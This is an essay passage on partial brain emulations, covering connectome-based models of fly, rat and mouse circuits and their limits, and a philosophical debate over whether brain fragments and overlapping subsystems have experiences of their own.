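A partial emulation starts with a wiring map. Researchers preserve a brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The largest dense map of a mouse brain, which the MICrONS project published in 2025, covers a cubic millimeter of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software detected the synapses, and people are still correcting a small fraction of the neurons. Many axons enter the cube from outside, and researchers can only speculate about which neurons they come from (Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues, 2026, *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)*).

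A wiring map shows which neurons can affect which, but not how each one responds. Electron microscopy reveals little about a neuron's ion channels or the receptors at its synapses, so modelers have to choose a rule for how each neuron responds to its inputs. The simplest common choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It has a single voltage, which inputs raise or lower and which leaks back toward a resting level. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. More detailed models divide a neuron into many compartments, each with its own voltage and ion channels.

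Modelers also need a strength for every synapse. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modeled nearly the whole brain of a fruit fly, using a map called FlyWire. If v is a neuron's voltage above its resting level in millivolts, g is its input and t is the time in milliseconds, each neuron follows

dv/dt = (g − v) ÷ 20  
dg/dt = −g ÷ 5.

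When an excitatory neuron fires, g rises in each neuron it connects to by 0.275 per synapse. When an inhibitory neuron fires, g falls by the same amount. A neuron fires when its v passes 7. Solving the equations shows that v peaks at about 16 percent of a sudden rise in g, so about 160 excitatory synapses must act simultaneously to make a resting neuron fire.

Only some of this comes from the mapped fly. The synapse counts do, apart from software errors. Another program predicted each neuron's transmitter from the microscope images, and Shiu and colleagues used these predictions to decide which neurons excite and which inhibit. They took most of the electrical constants from earlier studies of flies. They chose the value 0.275 themselves, so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second would make a motor neuron for feeding fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

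Recordings of the same animal's activity would help fill in the missing values, but researchers rarely have both a wiring map and recordings from one individual. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that even with both, many different sets of values often fit the recordings. Researchers may have to stimulate or silence particular neurons to find out which set is right.

A model of part of a brain needs a substitute for the input it would get from the rest. In *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)*, Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026) report that their model of the part of a young rat's cortex that handles touch showed no activity when they first ran it. They estimated that its neurons lacked about two synapses from outside the model for every one they had from inside it, and about seven for every one in a smaller portion of the model. They replaced the missing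 input with random fluctuations, independent for each neuron, and adjusted the strength of the fluctuations until each population of neurons fired at a realistic rate.

Random input creates a fourth kind of boundary, besides missing, recorded and responsive inputs. Unlike the signals that reach a real piece of cortex, independent noise signals aren't coordinated with one another and don't change in response to what the cortex does. The principle of organizational invariance implies that a perfect model of the rat's cortex with this input would have the same experience, if any, as living rat cortex with noise generators in place of its outside connections.

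The silent model may not have matched isolated tissue either, because even small isolated slabs of living cortex produce occasional bursts of activity. But the slabs came from other animals, and a simulation lasting only a few seconds could easily have missed a burst.

### What existing models contain

The rat model is a successor to one that Henry Markram's Blue Brain Project in Switzerland published in 2015. *Large-scale biophysically detailed model of somatosensory thalamocortical circuits in NetPyNE* reports that the earlier version had 37 million synapses and over 31,000 neurons of 207 types.

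A much larger model, published in November 2025, runs on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) calls it a "virtual copy of a whole mouse cortex", with almost ten million neurons in 86 regions. But nobody has mapped every synapse in a whole mouse cortex. According to GeekWire, the researchers built the model from a database of cell types and a database of connections between areas. Its overall layout may well be realistic, but these data don't specify which individual neurons connect in any one mouse. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows the model simulating a cortex at rest.

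Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) ran a version of the fly model on Intel's Loihi 2 neuromorphic chips (*Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*). Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes connecting the fly model to a simulated body.

The table compares these systems with the MICrONS map and the Potjans-Diesmann model, a widely used model of a small patch of cortex. The percentages assume a rat's brain has about 200 million neurons and a mouse's about 70 million.

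| System | Neurons | Synapses | Share of the source brain | Detail of each neuron | Boundary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain microcircuit (2015) | 31,346 | 37 million | 0.02% of a rat's neurons | Many compartments | Artificial background current |
| Its successor (2026) | 4.2 million | 13.2 billion | 2% of a rat's neurons | Many compartments | Noise adjusted to give realistic firing rates |
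| Potjans-Diesmann microcircuit, including on SpiNNaker | 77,169 | 300 million | No particular brain | One voltage, with the same constants for all | Random spikes or a constant current |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | Almost 10 million | 26 billion | The cortex, or 14% of a mouse's neurons | Many compartments | Simulated at rest, with only the cortex modeled |
| MICrONS cubic millimeter | 120,000 | 523 million | 0.2% of a mouse's brain | Shape and connections, but no rules | None, because it is a map |
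| Fly brain model | 127,400 | 50 million | Nearly the whole brain, without the nerve cord | One voltage, with the same constants for all | Random spikes to chosen neurons |
| Fly brain on Loihi 2 | 140,000 | 50 million, merged into 15 million connections | As above | As above, with rounded values | As above |
| Embodied fly | 140,000 | 50 million | As above | As above | A few senses of a simulated body |

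### The Potjans-Diesmann model

Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann's model represents the tissue under one square millimeter of cortical surface. It has 77,169 neurons in eight populations, one excitatory and one inhibitory in each of four layers. The human cortex has roughly 16 billion neurons, about 207,000 times as many. This comparison covers only size, because none of the model's wiring comes from a human.

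*The cell-type specific connectivity of the local cortical network explains prominent features* (Potjans and Diesmann, 2011) combined two earlier surveys of cortical wiring, one from slices of rat and cat cortex and the other from the visual cortex of cats, with results from other experiments. In a typical experiment, researchers recorded from pairs of neurons and counted the connected pairs. Some estimates are based on hundreds of pairs, but for connections among the inhibitory neurons of layer 5, Potjans and Diesmann found only one usable result, in which three of five pairs were connected.

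Potjans and Diesmann used these data to calculate 64 connection probabilities, one for each combination of a sending and a receiving population. All finer detail is random. According to *Cortical Microcircuit (Potjans & Diesmann, 2014)*, the official description by INM-6, the research group that maintains the model, a computer draws the sender and receiver of each connection at random from the two populations. It may connect a neuron to itself. It then draws a strength and a delay for the connection.

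For example, layer 4 has 21,915 excitatory neurons, and the probability that one connects to another is 0.0497. If a population of N neurons connects to itself with probability C, the number of connections is

ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − 1/N²),

which comes to about 24.5 million, or 1,100 per neuron. Suppose researchers build the model twice, using different random numbers. A pair of neurons that is connected in the first version has only about a 5 percent chance of being connected in the second.

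Relabeling the neurons within a population, which all follow the same rule, hardly improves the match. The number of ways to relabel 21,915 neurons has about 86,000 digits, while the number of possible wirings has about 41 million. Even the best relabeling would match fewer than one connected pair in ten. Two versions of the model are therefore almost certainly not isomorphs of each other, and neither is likely to be an isomorph of any real patch of cortex.

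*Impact of higher order network structure on emergent cortical activity* reports that the 2015 Blue Brain model has seven wirings with the same statistics. If all seven represent the tissue equally well, none of them is a copy of a particular piece of it.

The Potjans-Diesmann model's inputs are also artificial. *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* (van Albada, Rowley and colleagues, 2018) reports that about half of the synapses on the model's neurons come from inside the patch, so the model has to replace the rest. An excitatory neuron in layer 4, for instance, has 2,100 outside synapses, each receiving an average of 8 random spikes per second, for a total of 16,800. The official version now uses a constant current instead of these spikes, and INM-6 reports that this leads to similar activity statistics. The model also has 902 simulated thalamic neurons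 that fire at random for a hundredth of a second to imitate a brief stimulus.

The neuron populations in Potjans and Diesmann's cortical microcircuit model fire at rates like those in awake animals, including the low rate of excitatory neurons near the surface of the cortex. According to INM-6's *Cortical microcircuit documentation (Potjans & Diesmann 2014)*, this means the number of connections between populations largely explains why some fire more than others. The model doesn't have to copy a real patch of cortex to show this.

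The model does reproduce a statistical type of circuit. At a grain coarse enough to treat each of the eight populations as one component, with its average activity as its state, the model might even duplicate a real patch. But Senk, Kurth and colleagues note in *Constructive community race* (2025) that a theory with equations only for the populations also reproduces the main statistics of their activity. The individual neurons are therefore unnecessary at that grain, and eight suitably connected electronic devices might duplicate the patch too, though few people would expect them to see anything.

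The organizational invariance principle doesn't imply that matching the statistics of a brain's wiring is enough for experience. It may be enough, since two people can both see red even though their cortical wiring differs, but that claim needs a further law about which differences in wiring leave experience unchanged. A person's visual cortex also has specific connections that make some neurons respond to edges and others to movement. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) describes the Potjans-Diesmann model as "generic early sensory cortex", and nothing in the model's wiring or inputs makes it a circuit for sight rather than touch. If the model had an experience, it is hard to see what would determine the content.

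*Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* describes a 2024 model that represents each area of one human hemisphere with a square millimeter of simulated cortex. The model spans the hemisphere but contains only a tiny sample of it, so it is a poor guide to what a complete hemisphere would do, let alone experience.

### A small region in detail, or a whole brain without it

The Blue Brain successor has far more detailed neurons than the Potjans-Diesmann model. Reimann and colleagues used 1,017 reconstructions of real neurons to give each of the 4.2 million neurons a realistic branching shape. They placed the neurons in a digital atlas, and an algorithm chose synapses mostly from places where two neurons' branches came close together. Isbister and colleagues then added ion channels and synapses that release their transmitter at random, as real ones do.

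But a plausible-looking circuit can have the wrong causal organization even when its neurons are modeled in great detail. Researchers had reconstructed most of the neurons from brain slices, and slicing had cut off the longer branches. Where data about young rats were missing, the modelers used data from mice, adult animals or neighboring parts of the cortex. When they tested the wiring algorithm against the MICrONS map, it failed for some types of inhibitory neuron, which connect more selectively than their shapes alone would predict. After the researchers rewired the model to include these preferences, the inhibitory populations were more strongly inhibited and needed more outside input to fire at realistic rates.

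The fly model covers nearly a whole brain and takes its wiring from one fly, but its neurons are very crude. The wiring matters to how the model behaves. Stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second activated the feeding motor neuron in every run of the original model. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths, this happened in only 1 of 100 versions.

The model's crude neurons also make it behave differently from a living fly. They are all silent until something stimulates them, whereas many neurons in a living fly are active without any particular stimulus. Even when the sugar-sensing neurons fire 200 times a second, only 455 of the model's 127,400 neurons respond. In a living fly, stimulating cells called Phantom neurons makes the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, extend. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom neurons do this by silencing other neurons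 that hold the movement back. In the model those neurons are already silent, so stimulating the Phantom neurons has no effect.

Shiu and colleagues also left out most chemical modulators, as well as direct electrical connections between neurons, which electron microscopy didn't reveal. They had to assume that the transmitter glutamate always inhibits, though in flies it sometimes excites. When they assumed instead that it excites, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model. So although the model uses a real fly's wiring, its rules are wrong in ways that affect behavior. The principle also requires the model's state to correspond to a living fly's, and it doesn't, because the model is nearly silent.

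Whether omitting most of the brain is a more serious weakness than simplifying its neurons depends on what produces experience. If a few visual areas exchanging signals are enough, a sufficiently accurate copy of a small region might have experience even if a crude copy of the whole brain had none. If experience requires an architecture that spans the brain, a copy of a small region will lack that architecture however detailed it is, while a crude copy of the whole brain at least preserves the large-scale connections.

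A model built from the MICrONS cube could combine real wiring with detailed neurons. If researchers corrected the map and measured how the neurons and synapses behave, the model could copy part of one mouse's cortex rather than a statistically typical cortex. It would still cover only about 0.2 percent of the brain. To replay its boundary inputs, researchers would also need recordings from the living mouse of the signals in every axon entering the cube, which no current method can provide.

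### Giving the fly a body

In the embodied fly, the brain model receives inputs from a simulated world instead of chosen inputs. The virtual fly follows taste cues toward food, stops to clean its antennae when virtual dust settles on them, and eats. Every 15 milliseconds, the program sends sensory signals to the brain model, calculates the response and moves the body. The movement changes the next sensory signals, so the model's inputs depend on its outputs, unlike inputs from a recording.

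The responses differ from those of a real fly's body, though. Eon Systems calls the visual signals "decorative" because they currently hardly affect the simulated fly's behavior. A real fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, and the model uses only a few of them. The developers set by hand how strongly these neurons affect steering or speed. Controllers trained to imitate how real flies walk then determine the leg movements. The developers compare this to predicting what a car will do from the steering wheel and pedals, without simulating the engine.

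Using such controllers is a reasonable way to produce recognizable behavior, but they replace much of the nervous system. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* reports on a map of a fly's entire nervous system, published in June 2026, which suggests that many local circuits share control of behavior with the brain. If so, the controllers may replace important parts of the fly's organization, not just the details of how it moves its legs.

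### The right activity for the wrong reasons

A model can reproduce recorded brain activity without having the brain's causal organization. Before the MICrONS researchers mapped a cube of mouse cortex, they recorded tens of thousands of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. Researchers use recordings like these to train artificial neural networks to predict each recorded neuron's response to a video. Training adjusts a network's connections until its predictions fit the recordings, and a good network can also predict responses to videos it wasn't trained on.

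But the network's internal connections need not resemble the mouse's. Suppose that neuron X in the cortex responds to a moving edge, and that X makes neuron Y fire a moment later. An artificial network could calculate both responses directly from the video. If u is the edge signal and a prime marks the next step, the cortex follows

x′ = u  
y′ = x,

while the network stores the edge signal in a separate memory m and uses that to predict Y:

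x′ = u  
m′ = u  
y′ = m.

If x and m start at the same value, the predictions for X and Y are right for every possible video. But if a researcher holds X at 0 in both systems, Y stops responding to the edge in the cortex and still responds in the network, where its signal doesn't pass through X.

Training the network on experiments in which researchers silenced neurons would not necessarily solve this. The network might receive "X is silenced" as another input and learn to predict that Y will stop. It would then correctly predict the effect of silencing X, but silencing its own unit for X would still have no effect on Y. To duplicate the cortex, the network needs a part that plays the role of X, and interfering with that part must have the same effects as interfering with X.

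Models of cortical circuits have a similar problem. Researchers check new versions of the Potjans-Diesmann model by comparing neurons' firing rates, regularity and correlations with reference data. Senk and colleagues report that the correlations stay the same when every connection has the average strength for its type, so this check can't show whether a model has the right individual strengths. The human hemisphere model reproduced some features of brain scans only when the connections between areas were strong enough. This shows that the chosen strengths can produce the activity, but it doesn't show that a human brain has the same strengths.

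The fly model passed a harder test. Shiu and colleagues used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis extended. It did for 10 of the 11 types that the model had predicted would cause this, and for 4 of the 95 types that the model had predicted would have no effect. These results are much better evidence about causes than a match with recordings, because the researchers intervened on the flies' neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend that researchers judge emulations partly by how they respond to such controlled disturbances. But Shiu and colleagues observed only one movement, so their test supports the model's broad pathways and doesn't confirm the rule for each neuron.

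### Physical neurons and simulated ones

Some people think a neuromorphic circuit is a better candidate for experience than a program that simulates the same neurons, because the circuit's physical units signal one another somewhat as neurons do. According to integrated information theory, this difference could determine whether a system has any experience.

Under the principle of organizational invariance, neuromorphic hardware has no advantage over an ordinary computer if the computer can implement the same combinatorial-state automaton (CSA). Chalmers argues that it can, because regions of its memory can hold the states of the components and its processor can make each state depend on the others as the CSA specifies.

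Real neuromorphic systems are also more like ordinary computers than the contrast between the two suggests. SpiNNaker, designed at the University of Manchester, consists of many small digital processors running software. Van Albada and colleagues, who ran the Potjans-Diesmann model on it, write that the distinction between simulation software and neuromorphic hardware "is not clear-cut". The fly brain on Loihi 2 uses 1,440 processing cores for about 140,000 neurons, an average of almost 100 per core. BrainScaleS, developed in Heidelberg, comes closer to having physical neurons because it uses analog circuits whose voltages change somewhat like a neuron's.

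Connections need not have a lasting physical form either. In one system that Senk and colleagues review, a random-number generator recreates the connections whenever a neuron fires, so they don't have to be stored in memory. If it recreates the same connections each time, the neurons still affect one another according to the rules. This is consistent with the principle, but someone who thinks physical connections matter in themselves would say the system lacks something essential.

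Neuromorphic copies can also run at a different speed from the brain. SpiNNaker first ran the Potjans-Diesmann model about 20 times slower than real tissue, and a later neuromorphic system ran it 20 times faster than real tissue. Chalmers's thought experiments about replacing neurons don't directly cover copies running at such different speeds, because a chip that was 20 times too slow couldn't take over from a neuron in a working brain.

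Moving a model onto a chip can also change its organization. On Loihi 2, Wang and colleagues had to store connection strengths as whole numbers between −256 and 255, although the original values ran from −2,405 to 1,897. The strongest inhibitory connection therefore lost almost nine-tenths of its strength. They also changed how outside signals reach the sugar-sensing neurons. They tested the result by comparing average firing rates in the sugar experiment, in which only a few hundred neurons are active. A match there doesn't show that the other neurons would respond correctly, and the test could miss a connection that was far too weak if the neurons it links never fired.

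## Do parts of an intact brain have experiences of their own?

Suppose part of a brain would have experiences if it ran alone with suitable inputs. That part already runs inside the intact brain, so either it has experiences of its own there, alongside the person's, or its surroundings somehow prevent them. If its surroundings prevent them, an accurate copy of the part could have experiences that the original never had inside the brain.

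Blackmon (2016), in *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions*, argues that an ordinary human brain hosts many minds at once. His evidence comes from people who lose the use of a hemisphere, permanently or for a few minutes.

### Losing a hemisphere

After surgeons remove or disconnect a hemisphere, some patients finish college and hold regular jobs, and nobody doubts that they are conscious. The Wada test temporarily disables one hemisphere. Clinicians use it before brain surgery to find out which hemisphere handles a patient's language and memory. They inject a barbiturate into the artery that supplies one hemisphere, and while that side is anesthetized, the patient tries to name objects and remember them. When the drug wears off, the clinicians repeat the test on the other side. Blackmon (2021), in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious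 Systems*, quotes a patient who noticed nothing different when the right side was anesthetized. When the left side was, the patient "had no words," though every word seemed to be on the tip of the patient's tongue.

Blackmon's argument assumes that what a physical thing experiences depends only on its intrinsic physical properties, which are the ones any exact duplicate of it would share. A person's blood type is intrinsic in this sense. Their weight isn't, because a duplicate on the Moon would weigh less. The argument then has four steps:

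1. Some patients experience the loss of a hemisphere.
2. To experience that loss, a subject must first experience interacting with the hemisphere and later experience its absence.
3. The experience of interacting with the hemisphere depends on the intrinsic properties of some part of the brain that survives the loss. Anything that included the lost hemisphere could not interact with it or be left behind by it.
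4. So the surviving hemisphere, or some part of it, had experiences before the loss.

The patient doesn't have to notice the moment of loss, just as someone can experience losing a wallet without noticing when it happened. Since either hemisphere could have been the one that survived, Blackmon concludes that a typical brain has at least three minds, one for each hemisphere and one for the whole.

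Blackmon then applies the same reasoning to strokes and to the ordinary death of brain cells. People stay conscious when they lose a neuron, so he concludes that the whole brain except that neuron has a mind, the whole brain except a different neuron has another, and so on. A brain with 86 billion neurons has 86 billion parts that lack exactly one neuron and about 3.7 × 10²¹ that lack exactly two. He thinks some parts have too little tissue or structure for a mind, but he doesn't try to say where that limit is.

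### From "conscious after" to "conscious before"

The third step is the weakest. When a tree loses a branch, nobody infers that the rest of it was already a second tree beforehand. Similarly, the patient who experiences the loss may be a person whose mind used to depend on two hemispheres and now depends on one. Blackmon defines "detachment" as losing something one interacted with, not losing a part of oneself, but patients' reports don't show that anyone experienced detachment in that sense.

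In his later paper, Blackmon calls the rival view the "two-step" hypothesis. On this view, the conscious region would shrink to one hemisphere during a Wada test, expand back to the whole brain, then do the same with the other hemisphere. He objects that the surviving hemisphere remembers having words. If it had no experiences before the injection, then either the memory is false or the hemisphere remembers what it was like to be something else, the whole brain. He also finds the hypothesis extravagant. A magnetic pulse can disable a bit of cortex for milliseconds, and a new conscious region would have to appear and vanish each time.

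Neither objection is decisive. If the subject is a person and not a particular piece of tissue, the memories are the person's and they are accurate. Similarly, a company that closes one of its two offices carries on in the other with its records intact, although the remaining office was never a company itself. Brief changes aren't a problem either, since on this view the pulse only changes which tissue the same subject depends on.

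The argument must also account for how disconnection changes the remaining tissue. Blackmon's assumption about intrinsic properties lets us infer that one piece of tissue has an experience because another does only if both are in the same physical state. By the time a patient responds to anything, the surviving hemisphere has gone seconds or minutes without the other's signals, and its activity has changed. Such changes can be drastic. Surgically isolated hemispheres, for example, show sleep-like waves. Perhaps a hemisphere supports a complete experience only after it has adjusted to working alone.

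The Wada evidence also has limits. Blackmon notes that the drug usually reaches only the regions supplied by two of the three main arteries, so part of the anesthetized hemisphere typically stays active. The patient who had no words could have described this only later, when both hemispheres were working.

In all these cases, the brainstem survives along with the hemisphere. Someone who thinks experience arises in the brainstem could say that the same mind was present throughout and only lost an elaborate organ. Blackmon answers that this view would make all the work of the prefrontal cortex unconscious, which he considers a radical departure from neuroscience. He adds that the brainstem has parts too, so the same argument would apply to them. The second answer is better, because some neuroscientists do accept the view he considers radical.

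### One atom fewer

Merricks (2003), who rejects Blackmon's conclusion, provides a stronger argument based on a much smaller loss. In *Maximality and Consciousness*, he imagines a woman who loses one atom from a finger. The instant afterward, she is conscious, and her remaining atoms are exactly as they were the instant before the loss. If consciousness is intrinsic and depends only on how a thing's atoms are arranged, then the collection of those atoms was also conscious before the loss, when it was only part of her.

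This version doesn't need memories or patients' reports, and it works just as well for a neuron, whose loss barely alters the rest of the brain's activity. So if experience depends only on intrinsic physical properties, every head contains many overlapping subjects. But each of them is nearly the whole brain, so the result is much less informative about small fragments. If half of someone's brain vanished, the other half would stay in its old state for an instant, but nobody knows whether that instant would contain any experience. Keeping the half in its old state for longer would require supplying all its missing signals, as in Mallah's thought experiment, and no patient has been in that situation.

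### Where to stop

Thomas Nagel anticipated the proliferation of minds in 1971, when he wrote about patients with surgically separated hemispheres. He noted that suitable cuts could also separate vision, hearing and speech within one hemisphere, so one might attribute a mind to each of these too. "Where is one to stop?" he asked. He thought that if the number of minds in a brain was largely arbitrary, there was no longer any point in asking how many there were.

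Blackmon replies that the number of minds isn't arbitrary, and that we just don't know how much brain is enough for a mind, which we didn't know before either. The reply is fair, since a number can be enormous without being arbitrary. But if the minimum amount of brain is vague, there is no exact number of minds, even though there are certainly a great many.

The philosopher Peter Unger found it "very disturbing" that vast numbers of individuals might be tasting his chocolate with him, and he preferred to believe that the mind is not physical. Blackmon points out that Unger reacts to the conclusion without identifying a faulty step in the argument. Introspection provides no evidence for or against these extra subjects. If a brain contained many overlapping subjects, Blackmon expects that each would introspect and report, "Nobody here but me!" They would share one mouth, and in normal life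 their reports would agree.

### Denying that minds nest

Merricks finds the extra subjects unbelievable. If many conscious beings sat in his chair, a haircut would kill some of them and so be tantamount to murder. He would also be married to many beings at once. He therefore insists that only one conscious being sits there. Since he also holds that consciousness is intrinsic, he has to deny that the arrangement of a thing's atoms determines whether it is conscious. His view is incompatible with the principle of organizational invariance, because the woman after her loss and the matching part of her before it have the same organization and are in the same state, yet he says that only one of them is conscious.

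In *Maximality and Microphysical Supervenience*, Sider (2003) keeps the claim that a thing's microphysics fixes its intrinsic properties but denies that consciousness is intrinsic. He calls a property maximal if, roughly, large parts of a thing that has it don't have it themselves. For example, all of a house except one window is not a second house, though it would have been a house if the window had never existed. Sider thinks being conscious is maximal too, so a woman's body minus a finger is not conscious while the finger is attached.

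But he grants that this part meets every intrinsic requirement for being conscious, and fails to be conscious only because it belongs to something larger that is. He calls anything that meets the intrinsic requirements "conscious*", whether or not it is part of something larger, and accepts that every head contains multitudes of such things. He suggests that we ignore them because it is convenient to keep our counts of people, cats and houses manageable.

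Merricks objects that this is the theory of many conscious beings in different words, and he seems to be right. If the conscious* parts differ from the whole only in what we call them, there is something it is like to be each of them. Sider's proposal is a way of counting conscious beings, and it doesn't remove any experiences. Sider is also untroubled by the multitudes because they share almost all their parts and "think" the same thoughts. That is true of a brain without one neuron, but not of the left and right hemispheres, which would have different experiences if they had any.

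A ban on nested minds can also disqualify the whole instead of its parts. In *The Nature of Mental States*, Putnam proposed that being in pain is a functional state of an organism, and added that no organism that can feel pain divides into parts that each have the right organization for pain. He wanted to stop a swarm of bees from counting as a single subject of pain. But if each hemisphere could feel pain without the other, the rule would seem to imply that a person with both can't. That implication fails only if each hemisphere needs the brainstem, because the brain can't be divided so that both halves get the same brainstem. The rule also doesn't solve Unger's problem. One neuron and the rest of the brain aren't two parts that could each feel pain, so the whole brain and the brain without that neuron both still qualify.

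### Surroundings and comparisons

Integrated information theory has the strictest ban on parts of a conscious brain having their own experiences. Under its exclusion rule, only the most integrated of several overlapping systems can have experience. Blackmon objects that whether a system is the most integrated depends on how it compares with other systems. So a region inside a larger conscious system can lack experience while an exact physical duplicate, running alone on a recording of the same signals, has it.

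Another odd consequence of the rule is that someone who knew that the theory was true and that they were conscious could work out, without looking, that they were not part of any larger system with more integration. Blackmon concludes that supporters of the theory should drop the rule and let conscious systems overlap. He admits that this wouldn't make consciousness fully intrinsic, because the amount of integrated information in a system also depends on background conditions.

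Making experience depend on surroundings does little harm to Sider's view, which is about when a word applies. It is a real problem for integrated information theory, which implies that the region and its duplicate differ in whether they feel anything, even though no difference within them accounts for this. Mogensen's holism avoids the problem for small pieces of cortex, which on his view have no experience of their own whether or not they are part of a larger brain. It doesn't avoid the problem for a piece as large as a hemisphere. If the activity there forms a complete pattern when the hemisphere is alone, but only part of a pattern when it belongs to a larger brain, then whether the hemisphere has its own experience still depends on its surroundings.

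Supporters of exclusion defend it partly by saying that every experience has definite borders. Mørch (2025) points out in *Why Consciousness Can’t Overlap* that this isn't enough, since a whole and one of its parts can both have definite borders. She offers a new argument based on the view that a subject is nothing more than a bundle of experiences that occur together. Suppose that experiences of a color, a sound and a smell form one subject. Then the color and the sound must be unified with the smell. But to form a smaller subject, and not just part of the larger one, the color and the sound must not be unified with the smell. These requirements contradict each other, so the smaller subject doesn't exist.

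The philosopher Luke Roelofs would reject the second requirement and count any unified set of experiences as a subject. Mørch replies that the visual part of her experience is a unified set, but she can easily conceive of it not being anyone's whole point of view. She allows that overlap would be possible if subjects were things separate from the experiences they have, but she sees no need to believe in such subjects.

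Mørch's argument gives good reason to doubt that two subjects can share the very same experience, but it less clearly rules out conscious parts of brains. A hemisphere might have its own experience of red, just like the person's but distinct from it, as two people can have matching headaches. Mørch interprets conjoined twins who share sensory signals as having at most separate copies of an experience. To extend her conclusion to overlapping brain regions, we would have to assume that one group of neurons can't contribute to two separate experiences at once.

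### Smaller subsystems

Even if minds can contain other minds, it doesn't follow that small parts of a brain have minds. *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, by Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules for the research organization Rethink Priorities, assesses the hypothesis that brains contain subsystems with experiences that the person can't access or report. The argument for this hypothesis has two premises: some neural subsystems would be conscious in isolation, and any subsystem that would be conscious in isolation is also conscious as part of a larger conscious system.

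The question has practical stakes for people who want to do as much good as possible. A chicken's brain has about 220 million neurons. If there were one conscious subsystem for every 220 million neurons, a human brain would contain about 400. Someone who gave each premise only a 20 percent chance, and assumed that a brain otherwise has a single subject, would expect

0.2 × 0.2 × 400 + 0.96 × 1 ≈ 17

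subjects per human brain. Even a hypothesis they considered unlikely could then affect how they compared human and animal suffering.

Fischer and colleagues give the first premise a low probability, partly because a feature that accompanies reports of experience in whole people may not be enough for experience in an isolated group of neurons. This concern is familiar from the search for neural correlates of consciousness.

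Their other reason comes from functionalism, which people often assume supports the hypothesis. On standard versions of functionalism, a state is conscious because of its relations to sensory input, behavior and other mental states, and the number of neurons doesn't establish those relations. So even if flies are conscious, the fact that a human brain has over 400,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's doesn't show that it contains hundreds of thousands of conscious subsystems. A group of 200,000 neurons in a human brain evolved to make a small contribution to what a human does, and nothing suggests that it is organized like a fly's brain, which evolved to control a whole animal. The extra neurons more plausibly make perception sharper or put things into finer categories. Functions such as selective attention are also unlikely to occur thousands of times in one brain.

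This is a strong objection to counting subsystems by counting neurons. It doesn't work against the overlapping subjects in Merricks's example, because a brain without one neuron has almost the same relations to the senses and to behavior as the whole brain. Hemispheres are an intermediate case, because each, with a brainstem, can see, remember and control part of the body. Each therefore has many of the relations that functionalism requires, though not all of those that the whole brain has.

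Fischer and colleagues recommend not acting for now on the hypothesis that brains contain conscious subsystems. Evidence could hardly settle it unless subsystems somehow became able to report their experiences, so any probability we give it should be low and is likely to shift with the next clever argument. Someone could just as easily devise a theory on which smaller brains suffer more intensely. The theories most favorable to conscious subsystems also make it more likely that mites and ants are conscious. Because invertebrates are so numerous, taking those theories seriously would probably be a reason to spend more on them than on humans.

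Their calculation assumes that the subsystems don't overlap. If it included every part that contains all of the brain except a neuron or two, a single headache would seem to become billions of headaches. Mørch reports a reply by Roelofs and Jeff Sebo, who suggest that overlapping subjects may share the same pain, and that only the pain matters morally, however many subjects have it, so counting it once for each subject would be double counting. This reply works well for subjects that differ by a neuron, but it doesn't help with two hemispheres that each have a separate pain.

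### Building a fragment and wiring it in

Suppose an engineer builds a silicon copy of a left hemisphere, with a copy of the brainstem to keep it awake, and runs it on recorded inputs. Suppose too that it has experiences. She then connects it to a living right hemisphere in two stages. At first, the right hemisphere only sends signals to the copy. Later, she attaches the copy's outputs too. At both stages, the signals reaching the copy happen to match the recording exactly, so connecting it changes nothing inside it.

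If experience depends only on what is inside a system, the copy keeps its experiences throughout. Once the outputs are attached, the combined brain may also have experiences, but the copy's experiences would continue within it. The principle of organizational invariance implies the same if it applies to fragments, because the copy has the same organization, state and inputs at every stage.

Under the exclusion rule, the copy keeps its experiences during the first stage because it can't yet affect the right hemisphere, so the two don't form an integrated system. After the second stage, the combined brain may be more integrated than the copy, which would end the copy's own experiences. Neither the engineer nor the copy could detect this, since all the copy's activity would be the same as before. On Sider's view, the only change is whether "conscious being" correctly describes the copy.

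Researchers already connect fragments to brains when they transplant organoids into rats, though the organoids probably had no experiences to lose. Connecting a copy that did have experiences could be a serious decision. Exclusion implies that it might end a subject's existence. If minds can nest, the subject would remain inside a larger mind that might never know about it.

Organizational invariance would also rule out experience in many partial duplicates if someone could show that the matching parts of a healthy brain have no experiences of their own. Introspection can't show this, for the reason Blackmon gives.

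## Does experience add up over subsystems?

If many fragments of a brain can have experiences, one way to estimate how much experience there is would be to add them up. The estimate that a human brain might contain 400 chicken-sized subjects uses this method, as does the idea that a thousand organoids would matter a thousand times as much as one. Additivity is the claim that the experience of a whole is the sum of the experiences of its parts. The claim could be about the number of subjects, the contents of their experience or the amount of it.

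Suppose Ann is listening to a song in one room and Ben is eating soup in another. There is one subject in each room and two in the building, so the number of subjects adds up. If both have a headache, there is more pain in the building than if only Ann had one, so the amount of pain seems to add up too. But the contents of their experiences don't combine into a single experience, because nobody in the building hears the song while tasting the soup.

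Suppose surgeons gradually connect the two brains until a single subject hears the song and tastes the soup together. The contents have combined, but the number of subjects has dropped from two to one. It isn't obvious whether the amount of pain has halved or stayed the same. When systems interact, we therefore have to ask separately whether contents, subjects and amounts of experience add up.

### One pain or two?

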